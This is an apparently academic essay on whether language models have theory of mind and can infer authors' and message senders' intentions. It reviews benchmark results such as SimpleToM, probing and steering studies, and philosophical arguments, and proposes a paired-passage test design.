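The inequality that limited how much a correct definition could show also applies here. Before seeing GPT-5's answers about a story, we should give it a 64.4% chance of predicting the behaviour correctly. Learning that it got the awareness question right can raise that chance to at most 0.644 / 0.985, or 65.4%. The awareness answer is therefore almost no help in telling which predictions GPT-5 will get right.

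Newer models have not reliably done better on this test. The best score on behaviour belongs to o1-preview, which is nearly a year older than GPT-5. The full version of o1, released three months after the preview, scored only 58.8%, and 60.2% when set to reason for longer. The models of 2026 may have closed the gap, but someone would need to run the test on them to find out.

Gu and colleagues also asked people 150 questions about 50 of the stories. People's accuracy dropped much less than the models' did between the awareness question and the other two. The sample was small, and the annotators had already removed stories on which people disagreed about what the character would do, so people should do well on the stories that remain. But that doesn't explain why a model would answer one question about a story correctly and get the next one wrong.

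### Worse than guessing

GPT-3.5 scored 7.6% on behaviour, which means it was right about roughly 87 of the 1,147 stories. Random guessing would give about 574 correct answers and almost never fewer than 520, so the model was responding to something in the stories rather than guessing. It nearly always predicted what the character would do if they knew about the mould.

GPT-3.5 often failed to identify that the characters were unaware, which may partly explain its results. It answered only 36.5% of those questions correctly. That can't explain the results of Llama 3.1 405B, which almost always answered that the character was unaware but then labelled ordinary behaviour unreasonable in 90% of the stories. These answers seem to be based on the facts rather than on what the character knows, which is the mistake that false-belief tests are designed to detect in young children.

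In one of the printed examples, GPT-4o's written reasoning shows the mistake. A venomous snake is hidden in Emily's toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox to the community garden. Asked whether he would offer to help her carry it or keep his distance and call animal control, GPT-4o chose animal control. It wrote that the neighbour would put safety first "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake in the toolbox, but its reasoning did not address how he could know. When asked directly whether the neighbour knew about the snake, GPT-4o answered correctly.

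Another possible explanation is that models expect the mould to matter later in the story, though this is only a conjecture. Writers rarely mention mouldy chips unless a character is going to find them, and models may have learned this pattern by learning to continue stories. A model might then judge that Mary doesn't know about the mould yet but predict that she will notice it before she pays, in which case its first two answers would not conflict. If so, models should do better when the mould is one of a dozen details, or when the same events appear in a shop's security log instead of a story. GPT-4o's reasoning about the snake doesn't support the conjecture, because it contains no mention of the neighbour finding out later. But a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it did addition was.

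The wording of the judgement question could imply that Mary knew the chips were mouldy. It states that she paid for the chips and did not report the mouldy chips, and we don't normally say that someone failed to report a thing she had never heard of. Gu and colleagues tried four other wordings, and the three leading models they tested this way never scored above 30%. However, all four wordings mentioned the action that Mary didn't take. The behaviour question avoids this problem because it doesn't mention what she did, so its results are better evidence of a gap.

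### Every character is unaware

In every SimpleToM story, the main character lacks the crucial information, so the right answer to the awareness question is always "no". A model could score 100% on this question by answering "no" without reading the story.

The researchers had a good reason to leave out characters who know the truth. If Mary knew about the mould, a model could correctly predict from the facts alone that she would report it, without considering her beliefs. But those stories are still needed to check the awareness scores. If the chips came in a clear jar with the mould in plain view, Mary would know about it, and all three answers should change. Harding and Sharadin recommend checks of this kind, and Trott and colleagues include one by having John see someone move the book in half of their stories.

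GPT-5 probably doesn't say "no" automatically, but some of its 98.5% score could come from a general tendency to assume that characters don't know things. If so, the gap between explicit and applied theory of mind would be smaller than it looks. That wouldn't support the view that models have theory of mind, since the gap would be smaller only because the models were worse at identifying what people know.

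### What a reminder restores

Gu and colleagues then tried to close the gap by changing the prompt. One method reminded the model of its own answer by including the awareness question and the model's reply before the question about behaviour. Another asked the model to think step by step. A third added a hint to that request: "Think carefully about what each person is aware or not aware of." They tested each method on three models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about behaviour, with the percentage for judgement in brackets.

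| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 49.5 (15.3) | 58.2 (10.0) | 67.0 (24.9) |
| Think step by step | 62.8 (39.2) | 57.2 (35.2) | 77.2 (39.4) |
| Reminder of its own answer | 82.8 (42.2) | 89.5 (25.8) | 96.9 (84.1) |
| Step by step, with the hint | 87.4 (86.7) | 87.5 (79.9) | 92.7 (77.8) |
| Reminder and hint | 93.5 (94.7) | 94.9 (90.7) | 96.9 (96.5) |

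The hint is the most interesting of these because it prompts the model to consider people's awareness without revealing that Mary is unaware of the mould. With the hint, all three models usually predicted the behaviour correctly. Without it, they often reasoned at length about the wrong thing, as GPT-4o did about the snake. This fits a suggestion discussed by van Duijn and colleagues that models use what they have learned about minds mainly when the context looks like a theory-of-mind problem.

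Harding and Sharadin's definition allows for some suitable way of wording the prompt, so on their account these three models come close to having the capacity. But whoever wrote the hint had already worked out that the answer depended on what Mary knew. Noticing this is part of the capacity too, and in everyday use often nobody is there to point it out. Someone who asks a model whether their colleague behaved badly may not have considered what the colleague knew, and may be asking for that reason.

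### Missing capacity or unused competence

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) sets out two hypotheses for why models fail at the applied questions. The first is that models lack some of the reasoning ability needed to get from a belief to a prediction. The second is that they have the relevant knowledge but don't reliably use it.

The researchers ran SimpleToM and three other tests on three open-weight models. On SimpleToM, Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.4% on awareness and 28.9% on behaviour. They then tried a reminder like the one above and a very short round of training. Before each question, they gave the model one answered question from the same type of scenario and adjusted a small set of added parameters in three steps to make the correct answer more probable. They undid the adjustment before the next question.

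| Help given to Llama 3.1 8B | Correct answers on behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| Brief training | 37.1% |
| Reminder | 63.2% |
| Reminder and brief training | 69.7% |

Saxena and colleagues are right not to conclude that the models already had theory of mind and weren't using it, because the help may have supplied part of what was missing. The result seems to favour that conclusion because nobody could learn theory of mind from a one-line reminder and three small adjustments.

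Reminding the model that Mary is unaware of the mould completes one step of the problem for it. The reminder may also allow a shortcut, since the model could then reject whichever option mentions mould. That rule would often give the right answer without any reasoning about what Mary wants or would do.

The training could instead help by teaching the model which type of option to pick, because the correct prediction in SimpleToM is always what an unaware person would do. A comparison with a second kind of training shows that the answers matter. Training Llama only on a story's text barely changed its overall SimpleToM score, from 51.5% to 51.7%, but training on an answered question raised it to 54.2%. The difference was larger on Hi-ToM, which asks about nested beliefs, such as what Alice thinks Bob thinks. There, training on the text left the score at 41.4%, while training on answered questions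 raised it to 54.4%. These gains could come from drawing out knowledge that Llama already had or from teaching it something about the test.

Some results suggest the recovery was narrow. When the researchers put an answered example in the prompt instead of using it for training, Llama's score on behaviour rose from 28.9% to 66.0%, but its score on judgement fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the example had brought out a general ability to reason from what Mary knows, both scores should have risen.

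Failure after help would not be conclusive either, because a different prompt might have worked. A hint raised Llama 3.1 405B's judgement score from 10% to about 80%. To separate the two hypotheses, someone could train a model on a mix of characters who know and characters who don't, so that no single type of answer is always correct, and then test it in unfamiliar settings. If a few training examples were enough for the model to predict well in all of those settings, unused competence would be the better explanation.

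The size of the gap also depends on how researchers measure it. In Gu and colleagues' results, the same Llama 3.1 8B scored 88.1% on awareness and 38.5% on behaviour, a gap of about 50 points instead of 70. The difference may arise because Gu and colleagues asked the model to reply with a letter, whereas Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. The German study covered only models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how much of the gap in a leading model is recoverable.

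### One theory or several

A model could answer questions about beliefs and behaviour correctly in one setting but not in another. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, argue that theory of mind is a theory, meaning one set of principles about how mental states cause behaviour. They tested GPT-4o for three features of such a theory. It should be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically; abstract, working equally well in different settings; and consistent, so that predicting actions from mental states fits with inferring mental states from actions. They didn't require the theory to be the one that people use.

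In the first setting, Jason stands next to a closed box, and there is a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has beliefs about the contents, and he likes apples, oranges or both. The model has to predict which container he will open. He should walk to the basket only if he thinks it contains something he likes and the box doesn't. Nine possible combinations of beliefs and three possible sets of preferences make 27 cases. The basket is the right answer in only four, so always choosing the box would be right 85% of the time. GPT-4o passed the test of coherence because its predictions were closer to the full rule than to always choosing the box or to rules that ignored beliefs or desires.

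The second setting has the same structure but a different story. A character at a foreign film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. Each could be an action film, a romance or both, and he has beliefs about which is which. Every case with the fruit has an exact counterpart with the films. If GPT-4o were using one abstract theory, its answers in one setting should predict its answers in the other almost perfectly, with a correlation close to 1. The actual correlations were much lower:

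| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two settings |
|---|---|
| What the character will do | 0.48 |
| What he believes | 0.78 |
| What he believes and likes, together | 0.39 |
| What he likes | 0.18 |

To test consistency, the researchers compared GPT-4o's predictions with its inferences in the opposite direction, using Bayes' theorem:

P(m | a, n) ∝ P(a, n | m) × P(m)

Here m is the mental state to infer, a is the action, and n stands for the other mental states, which the model is given. Suppose GPT-4o predicts that Jason would cross the room if he liked only oranges but would stay put if he liked only apples. If it is then told that he crossed the room, it should infer that he probably likes oranges. Its inferences didn't reliably fit its predictions in this way. GPT-4o also fell short on a more lenient test, which only required it to predict the action Jason had taken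 when given the mental state it had inferred.

The 0.48 for actions is less damaging than it looks. When one answer is right 85% of the time, a few mismatches lower the correlation a great deal. If a model gave all-or-nothing answers and chose the less common option in 15% of cases in each setting, it would get a correlation of 0.48 by giving matching answers 87% of the time. (Unrelated answers would match about 75% of the time, so this is still not impressive.)

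The two settings may also be less equivalent than the design assumes. Walking 50 steps for a fruit you like is little trouble, but some people would rather watch a romance they don't much want to see than wait nearly an hour and a half for an action film. A reasoner with a single, consistent theory of mind could therefore answer the two sets of questions differently. Muchovej and colleagues don't report how closely people's answers would match across the two settings, so we don't know how far below a human score GPT-4o's was.

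Neither point does much to explain the 0.18 for desires or the failures within a single setting. These results are good evidence that the May 2024 version of GPT-4o had no unified theory of this kind. The researchers expect other models to do similarly, but they tested only this one.

### Can a model learn causes from text?

The philosopher Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, argues that no standard language model could have such a theory, however well it did on tests:

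1. A system can't learn what causes what from non-causal statistics alone.
2. Language models learn only from non-causal statistics.
3. Theory of mind is a causal theory. It consists of principles such as "belief and desire combine to cause action".
4. So language models can't have theory of mind.

He takes the first two steps from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes seeing that two things go together from knowing what would happen if someone intervened. Tiehen's example comes from church records in Murcia, Spain, between 1600 and 1836. Rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the local church had prayed for it during the previous month. The economists who studied the records don't think that prayer brought the rain. They think that droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain. In Pearl's notation:

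P(rain | prayer) > P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) = P(rain)

The "do" means that someone makes the prayer happen, whatever the weather has been. The records fit both explanations, so a system could not tell which was right without some causal assumptions that it had not learned from the data. According to Pearl, standard language models start without such assumptions. In the Pringles story, such a model could learn that shoppers who think their food is fine usually pay for it, but not that they pay *because* they think so.

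Step 2 is the weakest part of the argument, because text contains causal claims and descriptions of people intervening, as well as records of which events go together. "I told her about the mould, and she put the can back" reports what happened when someone deliberately changed another person's belief. People learn much about causes from what others tell them, and it isn't obvious why a model couldn't. In the later stages of training, developers also reward a model according to what it produces, which is closer to acting and seeing the result than to studying church records.

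Tiehen could reply that a system with no concept of causation wouldn't understand a sentence about what made Mary put the can back. He points out that you could teach a system what pain is by telling it that bodily damage causes pain and that pain causes anxiety, but only if it already understood "causes". But his argument would then depend on whether a model can acquire that concept from text, and the example of prayer and rain doesn't show that it can't.

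He acknowledges that Pearl's claim about these models is controversial, and says he is mainly working out what follows if it is true. He also sets aside a rival account that would make step 3 false if it is right, on which we understand other people by using our own minds to simulate theirs instead of applying a theory.

Still, models do well on many tests of theory of mind. Tiehen replies that they must do so by a different mechanism from ours. Even if that is true, it may not matter much to whether they have the capacity, since a competence need not resemble the human one. Whether a test should look for the human method is a separate question.

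SimpleToM could be extended to test whether a model can predict the effects of changing someone's beliefs. In one version of the story, a shop assistant could tell Mary about the mould. In a second, the assistant could tell her while she has headphones on, and in a third, tell the man behind her in the queue instead. Mary finds out only in the first version, so the model should predict that she will report the mould only in that one. If a model consistently got such variations right without hints, it would be much harder to argue that it had learned nothing about how beliefs cause behaviour.

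## Attributing intentions to authors as a test case

In SimpleToM, readers can infer what Mary believes from the single fact that nobody can see through a Pringles can. Working out what an author meant takes more evidence. Some of it is in the text, such as the landlord taking one of the tenant's only two blankets. Some is about the author, such as whether they campaigned against landlords or were a landlord themselves. The audience matters, because a writer who expects readers to catch a hint can leave more unsaid. The occasion matters too, because praise of a landlord is probably sincere at his funeral but may not be in a newspaper during a rent strike.

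A reader uses this evidence to form a hypothesis about what the author wanted readers to see. In Bayesian terms, the author, audience and occasion set the prior odds of irony, and the text supplies the likelihood ratio. Suppose a reader knows nothing about the writer of the blanket story and starts at even odds. She judges its details to be 20 times as likely to come from a writer who wanted us to dislike the landlord as from an admirer, who would have little reason to mention that the tenant had only two blankets. The odds of irony become 20 to 1, or about 95%. If she knew that a landlords' association had commissioned the story, she might have started at 1 to 10 and ended at 2 to 1, or about 67%. The numbers are made up, and few readers do this calculation, but a good reader's verdict should depend on both the text and its source.

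Literary critics disagree about whether the author's intention fixes what a text means. W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued in 1946 that intention is the wrong standard for judging a poem, and other critics have since defended that standard. A reader can attribute an intention without taking a side, because someone who thinks a poem means more than its author had in mind can still say what the author intended.

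### Explaining, repeating and reading

A model that explains the idea of authorial intention has given a general description, and the textbook knowledge objection applies in full.

Now suppose the model interprets a famous poem, Robert Frost's "The Road Not Taken", which ends with the speaker predicting that he will one day claim to have taken the less travelled road. Many readers take the poem as praise of independence, but many critics point out that the speaker has already admitted the two roads were about equally worn, and conclude that Frost was gently mocking people who invent grand reasons for arbitrary choices. A model that gives the critics' reading may only be repeating it, as with Swift's *A Modest Proposal*. The answer shows that the model can connect the poem with a respectable published reading, which is useful, but a good search engine can do that too.

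One check is to alter the poem so that one road is covered in grass and the other is bare earth. The speaker's later claim would then be true, and the critics' reading would lose its main support. A model that still described the roads as equally worn would be repeating what critics have written about the original.

A model can't repeat a published reading of an unpublished text, so a correct verdict on one is much better evidence, although one success could be luck. But somebody has to know the right answer. The writer can record what she meant before anyone else reads the piece, but writers sometimes fail to get their meaning across, and a model shouldn't be marked wrong for missing an irony that no reader could detect. The fairest test passages are those where the writer's note agrees with what a panel of readers concluded independently.

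In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked with writers whose short stories had never appeared online. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B summarised the stories, and the writers judged the summaries. More than half of each model's summaries contained mistakes about the story, and the models struggled with difficult subtext, though the best summaries included thoughtful analysis of a story's themes. A model asked for a summary, like one asked for a blurb, isn't asked what the author meant, so the study partly tested whether the models could use the capacity rather than describe it. All three models are long out of date, so the study is worth repeating with current ones.

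### Models as interpreters of published texts

Other researchers have tested models on published texts, using measures less directly related to the author's intention. In *Do LLMs dream of antique hermeneutics?*, Dörpinghaus and Tiemann (2025) asked whether models can apply the methods of interpretation that theologians, philosophers and sociologists use. They gave four models Schiller's poem "Ode to Joy", a passage from the Acts of the Apostles, part of an essay by Kant, and the sentence "Good evening, ladies and gentlemen". They ran each model ten times on each text, asking it to divide the text into sections and count the people in it.

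The answers varied widely. Qwen 2.5 72B divided the German text of Schiller's poem into as few as 7 and as many as 83 sections, while ChatGPT-4 stayed between 24 and 27. Llama 3 70B found 11 to 37 people in the German text of Kant's essay, but 2 to 7 in the English text. Dörpinghaus and Tiemann conclude that the models were not applying any coherent method of interpretation.

The counts don't support a conclusion that strong. The right number of sections depends on whether a section is a stanza, a sentence or a train of thought, and the researchers report no counts by human readers for comparison. Two critics could also agree that the poem has nine sections and disagree completely about what Schiller wanted readers to feel. The results show that these models were unreliable at a loosely defined counting task, but they provide little evidence about how the models attribute intentions to authors,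 because nobody asked them what Schiller or Kant meant.

Pichler and Pagel (2026), in *Evaluating Humanities Theory Alignment in Large Language Models*, set tasks with clearer answers. They wrote German sentences about two short stories, Arthur Schnitzler's "America" and Wolfgang Borchert's "The Bread", and asked four models to label them. One set of labels came from the critic Wolfgang Iser, who was interested in the gaps a text leaves for readers to fill. For this set, the models had to mark each sentence as true in the story, false in the story, or left open.

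"The Bread" is a good choice for this. An old woman finds her husband in the kitchen at night, where he has secretly cut himself a slice of their scarce bread. He says he heard a noise, and she pretends to believe him. The next evening she gives him one of her own slices, with an excuse that neither of them believes. Borchert leaves readers to work out her real reason. The task covered only noticing that he leaves it open, which is one step towards saying what he wanted readers to make of it.

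The researchers compared a plain prompt, which only listed the labels, with one that also explained the relevant theory. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 with F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly applied labels. Averaged over the four models, the plain prompt scored higher on Iser's gaps, by 0.25 for Schnitzler and 0.20 for Borchert. It also scored about 0.16 higher on sentences that tested David Lewis's principles for deciding what is true in a work of fiction.

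The explanation of Iser's theory affected the models very differently, which the averages don't show. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 0.54 to 0.75 on Schnitzler and from 0.64 to 0.78 on Borchert, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from about 0.4 to almost zero on both. Random labels would have scored around a third, so Claude probably failed to answer in the required form, and its score is a poor measure of what it understood about gaps.

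Still, the experiment bears on the critic's suspicion that a model can produce a good description without being able to use it. The researchers supplied the description themselves, and it didn't help most of the models, much as more maxims would not have helped Ryle's chess pupil. This fits the earlier finding that models which defined literary techniques correctly often misjudged examples of them. Gemini's improvement suggests that a description can help a model that can already apply it.

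### What the sender of a message wants

The writer of a chat message also has intentions, and they are easier to control in an experiment than a novelist's. In the preprint *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026), an independent researcher, studied people who show a model something they have made. Some want acknowledgment, and others want criticism. Kwon asked whether the model's internal states distinguish these two intentions, and whether its replies do.

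The messages came in pairs that differed only in their openings. Both messages in a pair might end with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one, the sender is proud of the birdhouse and doesn't usually share things, while in the other the sender asks for bluntness and wants to hear about the flaws. The messages covered 60 objects, with eight wordings of each intention. Kwon trained a probe on the model's internal state just before it replied, using seven of the eight pairs of wordings, and tested it on the pair left out.

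The probe identified the sender's intention almost perfectly in all six models, which came from four families and had between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Several checks support the result:

- A classifier that saw only which words a message contained did no better than guessing on the new wordings, at 46% to 48%.
- In Qwen 2.5 3B, the probe's accuracy was 74% at an early layer, the sixth of 36, and reached 100% at the 24th. A cue that lay on the surface of the text should have been just as easy to read early on.
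- The probe also worked when both senders made an explicit request, one for celebration and the other for criticism. It scored at least 90% in the four models tested this way, against 69% for the words alone.
- Two models gave the same result, 99%, before any training to follow instructions. This fits Andreas's argument that predicting text teaches a model something about whoever wrote it.

In these messages, though, the sender more or less states the intention. A probe could succeed by detecting talk of criticism in any wording, which requires some understanding of words but little inference about a person. Kwon therefore ran a harder version in which the sender mentions only a circumstance, either that the birdhouse is a birthday present for their mother or that it is going into a portfolio. The probe was right 87% to 95% of the time, but predictions from the words alone were now right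 65% of the time.

Messages about birthdays are also warmer than messages about portfolios, so the probe might have been detecting warmth. To check, Kwon trained it on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones. Guessing would score 50%, and the probe scored 83% in Qwen 2.5 3B but 63% in Llama 3.1 8B. At least for Llama, this is weak evidence that the probe detects an inferred intention rather than the mood of the message.

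The replies were less consistent. Kwon counted a reply as respecting a wish for acknowledgement if it didn't offer feedback. Three models respected the wish 82% to 93% of the time. The other three, Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, did so only 57% to 65% of the time. Three people, one of them Kwon, labelled 60 of the replies without seeing the automatic labels, and mostly agreed with one another and with those labels.

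Kwon overstates the result in describing the intention as "discarded" in these three models. Llama offered feedback on about 43% of messages from people who wanted acknowledgement and 68% of messages from people who wanted criticism, so the sender's intention clearly made some difference to what it wrote. It is also debatable whether offering some feedback to someone who is proud of what they made is always a mistake, and Kwon concedes that a warm reader might do so.

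Kwon then tried to change the replies by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal state, a method called steering. The pattern came from a classifier like the probe. Steering raised the rate at which Qwen 2.5 3B respected the wish for acknowledgement from 65% to 98%. On a set of 24 messages, steering towards criticism produced 14 more offers of feedback than steering towards acknowledgement. None of 48 random patterns of the same strength had as large an effect, although one produced a difference of 13.

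However, the steered Qwen models also stopped giving feedback to most people who had asked for it. In one, the rate fell from 77% to 7%. Kwon argues that steering imposed one intention on every message rather than simply suppressing feedback, because the pattern was nearly unrelated to the one for offering feedback. Even if so, a model that ignores a plain request for criticism has not got better at acting on what people want. Kwon is open about such results, and also reports that steering failed a control on a different pair of intentions, wanting a sympathetic listener and wanting help.

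Instructions had mixed effects. Stating the sender's wish raised Qwen 2.5 3B's rate from 65% to 93%, but telling it to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered it to 45%. In SimpleToM, a similarly general hint about awareness had helped a lot. A hint that brings out one use of a capacity may not help with another, or may make it worse.

Kwon's study is good evidence that small models carry information about what a sender wants, and that this information doesn't fully control their replies. It is weaker evidence about how models handle an author's intentions, because a sender with a birdhouse wants one of two things and has usually said which, while the blanket story's author wants readers to draw a conclusion that contradicts what the narrator tells them.

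### Do a model's words mean anything?

All of this assumes that when a model outputs "the author is being ironic", it has at least made a claim. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that. Their argument is short:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced them had suitable intentions, and suitable beliefs about what the words mean.
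2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

If they are right, a model's output is like an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like a sentence, so the model neither describes how readers detect irony nor attributes irony to anyone.

In support of step 1, they imagine that Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. They expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, her intention determines which kind of bat her sentence was about, even though her listeners would naturally think she meant a cricket bat. They then extend the point to all words, arguing that sounds and marks have meaning only under the conventions of some language, and that something about the speaker has to determine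 which conventions apply. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Toronto and probably about a car in London.

They don't require a conscious intention, only that Sita's thought about the animal leads her to say the word. But they argue that a model doesn't meet even this condition, because it learns only which tokens tend to follow which. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its numbers indicates that they stand for words. They add that the model gives "bat" the same numerical code whether the text is about animals or cricket.

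That last claim is true only of the input. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that the layers of a modern model repeatedly recompute the code for each word from the words around it, so "bank" ends up with different codes in texts about rivers and texts about money. Kwon's probe relied on this when it read the sender's intention at a point where the two messages had identical wording. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that no code, however sensitive to context, is *about* bats, but the model does more to separate the two meanings than they allow.

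Grindrod's paper predates theirs but contains a reply to step 1. Philosophers who ask whether models mean anything usually ask whether the models' internal states have the kind of content thoughts have. Grindrod doubts that they do, at least after pretraining alone. He argues that words are different because they belong to a language that existed before the speaker used them, and he gives two accounts on which a model can use that language meaningfully.

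Grindrod adapts the philosopher Gareth Evans's work on names. A community keeps a shared body of information about Aristotle. People who knew him, whom Evans called producers, added to it firsthand. Everyone since has been a consumer, who can refer to Aristotle by drawing on that information. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use. They depend on people who have encountered the things named, as we all do for historical figures like Aristotle.

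The other account comes from Ruth Millikan. A word survives because it does something useful for speakers and hearers, and that history gives it a function. A new use of the word is meaningful if that function helps explain why someone or something produced it. The ant's trail fails this test because it resembles a sentence only by coincidence. Grindrod thinks a model's output passes because training made the model sensitive to the reasons people used the word in the past.

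Both accounts have problems. Evans thought that a speaker must intend to join a particular naming practice, and Grindrod drops that condition. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a similar proposal by other philosophers and object that borrowing a word's meaning requires an intention to borrow it. They cite Saul Kripke's remark that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. Grindrod also admits that words such as "that" are a problem, because speakers often settle what such a word refers to by pointing or by tone of voice, which a model can't do. He suggests that intentions may be one of several routes to meaning.

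The essay *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* traces the meaning of a model's output to the model's designers. A thermostat has no intentions, but when it reads 70.3 degrees it displays a truth, because its makers designed it to show the temperature. Developers likewise design a model to give true and relevant answers. This could explain why an output counts as true or false, but no developer formed an intention about this particular use of "bat", so the context still has to determine which kind of bat the word refers to.

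Sita's case is not enough to establish step 1. It suggests that a speaker's intention settles the meaning when she has one, but it leaves open whether something else could settle it when there is no intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a model that answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats. They hold that no fact determines which kind of bat the answer is about, and that we choose the animal because that reading is more useful to us. Many people would find it more natural to say that the question had already settled which kind was meant.

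We can gather evidence about a model's capacities without settling this dispute. Suppose engineers replaced the model's words with two lights, green for sincere and red for ironic. If the right light came on for one new passage after another, the system would be reliably sorting passages by what their authors meant, whether or not a red light means anything. Descriptions can also be evidence without being meaningful, just as tree rings are good evidence of dry years but don't mean anything in any language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain knowledge from a model's output by treating it as if a competent speaker had produced it. So even if they are right, the textbook critic's question about how much a good description shows remains open.

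### Does attributing an intention require having one?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also claim, following Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, that models can't interpret other people's communicative intentions. One might defend this by saying that only a being with intentions of its own can recognise them in others.

This idea is appealing partly because of the word "attribute". Attributing irony to an author normally means asserting something, which people do intentionally, so in that sense a system without intentions attributes nothing. But this applies to reporting a conclusion, not to reaching one. A bank's software can separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes without intending anything, and if it is usually right about new cases, the bank has good reason to rely on it.

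A more interesting argument is that we understand authors by imagining ourselves in their place. A reader asks what *she* would have intended if she had called that landlord generous, and on this view a system with no intentions couldn't do that. People probably do interpret authors this way sometimes. They don't need to have had the same intention, since a historian who has never wanted to forge a charter can work out what a medieval forger was trying to gain. But the historian has many other intentions to reason from, so the example doesn't show that a being with none could do the same.

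Whether such a being could manage it is partly an empirical question. If imagining oneself in the author's place is the only method that works, a system without intentions should fail on unfamiliar texts, particularly where the author's purpose is unusual. If it succeeds there, some other method works. (It would also be possible to conclude that the system has intentions after all, and someone who attributes beliefs and desires to models by default might prefer that.)

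### A test with paired passages

Attributing an intention depends on both the text and its source, so a test can keep the text the same and change the source. An invented example is the passage "No tenant of Mr Harrow's has ever felt forgotten. He calls on every one of them, in person, on the first of the month." In one version of the item, the passage appears in a tenants' union newsletter during a rent strike. In the other, Mr Harrow's oldest friend says it in a toast at his retirement dinner. The model has to say whether the author means the praise sincerely. The praise is sincere in the toast but ironic in the newsletter, which implies that Mr Harrow visits on the first of the month because the rent is due.

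Suppose a test has 100 such passages, each presented twice, with authors or occasions that reverse the intended meaning. A model completes a pair only if it gets both items right. A model that ignores the author and occasion gives the same answer twice, so it gets 100 of the 200 items right but completes no pairs. A model that guesses at random also gets half the items right on average, and completes a quarter of the pairs.

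| How the model answers | Items right | Pairs complete |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the author and occasion | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses | about 50% | about 25% |
| Uses them for 60 passages and ignores them for 40 | 80% | 60% |
| Judges every item correctly | 100% | 100% |

Counting pairs separates the first two rows, which look the same if we count only items. It also makes a score of 80% on items look less impressive, because a model can reach it while ignoring the author in 40 of the 100 passages. Luck is unlikely to explain a good result, since a model that guessed would complete 40 or more pairs less than once in 1,000 attempts. And a model can't succeed by always giving the same answer, though it could on SimpleToM's awareness question.

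The weakness of this design is that a model could ignore the passage. It could complete the pair about Mr Harrow using only the rules that a union newsletter is ironic and a friend's toast is sincere. Kwon's messages have the same limitation, since the birdhouse sentence gives no clue to what the sender wants and a model could get the whole answer from the opening.

Adding a second passage for the same two sources fixes this. One example is "Mr Harrow is a hard man to please, and thirty years of trying have aged us all," which is a sincere complaint in the newsletter and affectionate teasing in the toast. A model then needs both the source and the passage to work out the answer. If the 100 passages form 50 sets of this kind, each with one passage of praise and one of criticism, a model that follows the rule about newsletters and toasts still completes 50 pairs. But it never completes a set,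 because it gets only two of the four items right in each. A model that guessed would complete about 3 of the 50 sets.

A model could still do well by using a slightly better rule, which is that friends mean their praise and enemies mean their criticism. Human readers use that rule too, and it is often right. Harder items would include an enemy who is sincerely grateful or a friend whose toast goes too far, with enough detail for a careful reader to recognize the exception. The test writers should also keep the passages unpublished and give them to people first. If people complete only 42 of the 50 sets, a model that completes 40 is reading about as well as they are.

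The same passages can test whether a model takes an author's intentions into account without being asked about them. A researcher could ask for a one-line summary of what the newsletter printed about Mr Harrow, instead of asking whether the praise is sincere. If the summary reported that the union had thanked him for his regular visits, that would show that the model had missed the irony, even if it had just answered the direct question correctly.

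## What would count as evidence that a model has a capacity

Reading the passages about Mr Harrow as well as people do would be much better evidence that a model can work out authors' intentions than explaining irony would be. In the earlier calculation, a good description raised the probability that a model has this capacity from 30% to only about 31%.

Now suppose that a model with the capacity passes a test on unpublished passages with probability 0.8, and a model without it passes with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 8, so a pass raises the odds that a model has the capacity from 3:7 to 24:7, or from 30% to about 77%. Among 1,000 models, 240 of the 300 with the capacity would pass, as would 70 of the 700 without it, so 240 of the 310 passes would come from models that have it.

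The estimate depends more on the share of models without the capacity that pass (0.1) than on the share of models with it that pass (0.8). If every model with the capacity passed, the estimate would rise only slightly, to 81%. If 1% of the models without it passed instead of 10%, the estimate would be 97%, and if 40% of them passed, it would be 46%. So the best way to improve a test is usually to work out how a model could pass without the capacity, and then change the test to prevent that.

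### Six kinds of evidence

The table lists evidence from weakest to strongest, assuming that a researcher adds each kind to the ones above it. An internal state that carries the information is, on its own, weaker evidence than success on new cases.

| Evidence | Rival explanation it excludes | Rival explanation it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Success on new cases absent from the training text | The model repeated a stored answer | A shortcut works on all cases of that type |
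| Success when wording and surface cues change | The shortcut relied on those cues | The question prompted a step the model would otherwise miss |
| Use without a prompt or reminder | The question did part of the work | The model has a trick for that one task |
| Consistency across tasks that draw on the capacity | The model has a separate trick for each task | One shortcut works on all the tasks |
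| An internal state that carries the information | The model never registered the relevant difference | The state has no effect on the answer, or tracks something similar |
| A change to that state changes behaviour as predicted | The model has the information but doesn't use it | The state tracks a shortcut |

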